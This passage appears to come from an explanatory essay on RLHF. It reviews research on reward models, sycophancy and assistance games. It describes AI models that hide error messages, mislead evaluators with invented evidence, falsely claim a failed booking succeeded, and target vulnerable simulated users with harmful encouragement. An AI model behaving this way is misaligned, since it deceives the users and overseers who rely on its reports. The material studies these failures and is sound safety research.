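Their second example concerns an agent that can suppress error messages while it installs CUDA. A visible failure is worth -5. Suppose a hidden failure is worth -6, because the user can't fix it promptly. If raters think there is a 20 per cent chance that a log without errors conceals a failure, they rate it at only 0.2 × -6 = -1.2, so the agent hides its failures. It would stop if they thought the chance was above 83 per cent. An agent that shares the human's goals may also hide things from her, but only when it expects her to benefit, whereas this agent hides the failure because the raters' mistake raises its score.

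Developers could try to correct for what raters believe. This works in the NumPy example if developers know how likely raters think a hidden success is. They can then recover the true rewards from the ratings, and a small error about those beliefs does only limited damage. The correction fails in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can recover only an average of the two values. The system could greatly overvalue suppressing errors and undervalue leaving them visible while remaining consistent with every rating.

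### Models that mislead their raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people. They trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. One read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs. They tried two reward models for the question-answering model, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people checked the code.

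The study hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Their approval rose after RLHF, but the correctness of the answers and programs barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
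| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model's wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This fits the idea that the flawed score caused the problem.

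A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much the experiment reveals about normal training. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

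Chandna and colleagues retrained the question-answering model on general preferences, using the full stories and a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, compared with staying near 50 in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. So the choice of model and other changes account for part of the difference.

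They retested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. The original measurements still show that those models misled people more after training. But the measurements are better evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones than of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

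### Models that learn whom to mislead

Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs up or down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this using other language models to simulate the users. They started from a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They trained the model directly on this feedback, without a separate reward model.

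One of their four settings resembles the booking case. A user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that she can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted approval, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

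Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which only 2 per cent of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. A test that averaged over all users would probably miss this, and the trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with their views).

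Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but had little effect on its harmful therapy advice, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the data. The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

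The results show that a simple training method can find and exploit vulnerable users. They don't show how common such users are, because all the users were simulated and the experimenters decided which behaviour they would reward. Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about them. Chandna and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this study, also think standard RLHF with paid raters may differ from training on user feedback, which they accept has taught models in real products to mislead people.

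An agent in an assistance game would have no reason to lie about the ticket, because the user's thumbs up would not get her to her destination. The experiment supports the argument's other claim, that an agent rewarded for favourable feedback has a motive to corrupt it, but does not test the prediction about assistance games.

### Small biases and stronger optimisation

Later studies suggest that ratings are only one source of the problem. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined an AI assistant in a simulated marketplace, where evaluators made decisions after talking to it. RLHF nearly doubled the harm to those decisions from paltering, which means misleading people with selected truths, while vague wording became less misleading. A rule against false statements would not have caught the increase in harm from paltering, because paltering uses true statements.

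Yang and colleagues used three tests to measure sycophancy at different stages of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For every model and test, the score just before preference training was at least 92 per cent of the score just after it, and at least 85 per cent of the finished model's score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test with two possible opinions, the pretrained models already sided with the user about 72 per cent of the time. A model can therefore agree with people because it imitates text in which people agree, even if it has no incentive to win their approval.

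This doesn't rule out manipulation under RLHF. The three models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, using methods without a separate reward model. Such training gives a model little chance to discover new ways of pleasing raters, whereas Williams and colleagues' model discovered them over repeated rounds.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three collections of human comparisons. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in the third, with many ties. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made unjustified moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and -2.3 in the third collection, so the bias depends heavily on who gives the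 ratings and what they are asked.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal result that optimising a learned reward can amplify biases in preference data. Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 55 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, and the best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score ÷ penalty weight). If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty weight is 0.05, the policy gives the flattering answer 98 per cent of the time.

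Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models on questions designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before her question increased such agreement by 7 percentage points. A profile can help an assistant work out what the user wants, but better information about her doesn't help her if the system uses it to predict what she would like to hear.

### What developers usually mean by reward uncertainty

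Developers sometimes describe RLHF systems as uncertain about the reward. They usually mean that they have trained several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. They may score each answer by the lowest of its ratings, or subtract a penalty that grows with the spread. Suppose three reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
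|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and correct | 6, 5, 6 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Exploits a quirk of the first reward model | 12, 4, 3 | 6.3 | 3 |
| Wrong, but convincing to most raters | 8, 8, 7 | 7.7 | 7 |

Using the lowest of the three models' scores rejects the answer that exploits a quirk. It still selects the convincing wrong answer, because all three models learned from people who fall for such answers.

Scoring a policy cautiously with an ensemble of reward models can reduce over-optimisation, in which the policy's score keeps rising while its true reward falls. Coste and colleagues found this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it, because the members often shared the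 same errors.

Training on an ensemble of reward models also doesn't give a policy an uncertain agent's reason to ask questions. Suppose half of the reward models score a hotel booking at 60 and half at -40. A policy trained on the average score books the hotel and gets 10, while one trained on the lowest score doesn't book and gets 0. An agent that considered both values equally likely would ask Alice whether she wanted the hotel and book only if she did, for an expected value of 30. The trained policy asks only if the reward models happen to score questions highly.

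Developers can send an answer back to human raters when the reward models score it differently. The new ratings then serve as evidence about the true reward in the training process, but the policy itself is still trained to maximize the resulting score.

### An assistant trained in an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues used an algorithm called AssistanceZero to train an assistant that is much closer to the agent in the theorems. It helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

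The assistant's neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. During training, the assistant searches through possible sequences of actions and values each one by its average reward over the predicted blueprints. The assistant therefore treats the human's actions as evidence about the goal. The best variant of a standard reinforcement learning method, which learned to predict and act at the same time, built only about 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero.

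Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with the first two stages of chatbot training. They pretrained a model to predict human building actions, then fine-tuned it to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows results with a simulated human.

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2.3% |
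| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned model and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone.

The comparison doesn't include full RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply because raters would have to judge single moves in isolation. It also doesn't test manipulation. The assistant could move, place blocks, break blocks or wait, but it could not talk to the player, alter the blueprint or change what she wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much of the house was built, how many actions people took and how helpful they found the assistant. The results show that developers can train an agent that learns a complex goal from human behaviour, but not that it would leave feedback alone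 if it had an effective way to corrupt it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, to get better results from the standard method. They warn that with this reward, the task is no longer an assistance game, and the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The experiment also shows how much work goes into the observation model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players. After five minutes, real players had finished 42 per cent of the house. Models that assumed near-optimal play had finished almost all of it, and models that only imitated recorded actions were too slow. The best model combined imitation with planning and had finished 44 per cent. It matched ordinary building well, but the comparison doesn't test how people respond to pressure or deception.

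During training, the experimenters knew the blueprint, so they could reward the assistant for true progress instead of for a person's approval. Chatbot developers rarely know the user's goal this precisely. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving a simulated user a written task that the assistant can't see, and having another language model judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the user without completing the task would still get a low reward.

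That would remove the reward for fooling the user, but the assistant would be scored on the judge's verdict instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against language-model judges. Grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness produced about 3 percentage points more unwarranted agreement than instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they expected this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest making the goal to pass tests that the user can't see. An assistant would then have a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed, if the hidden tests caught them.
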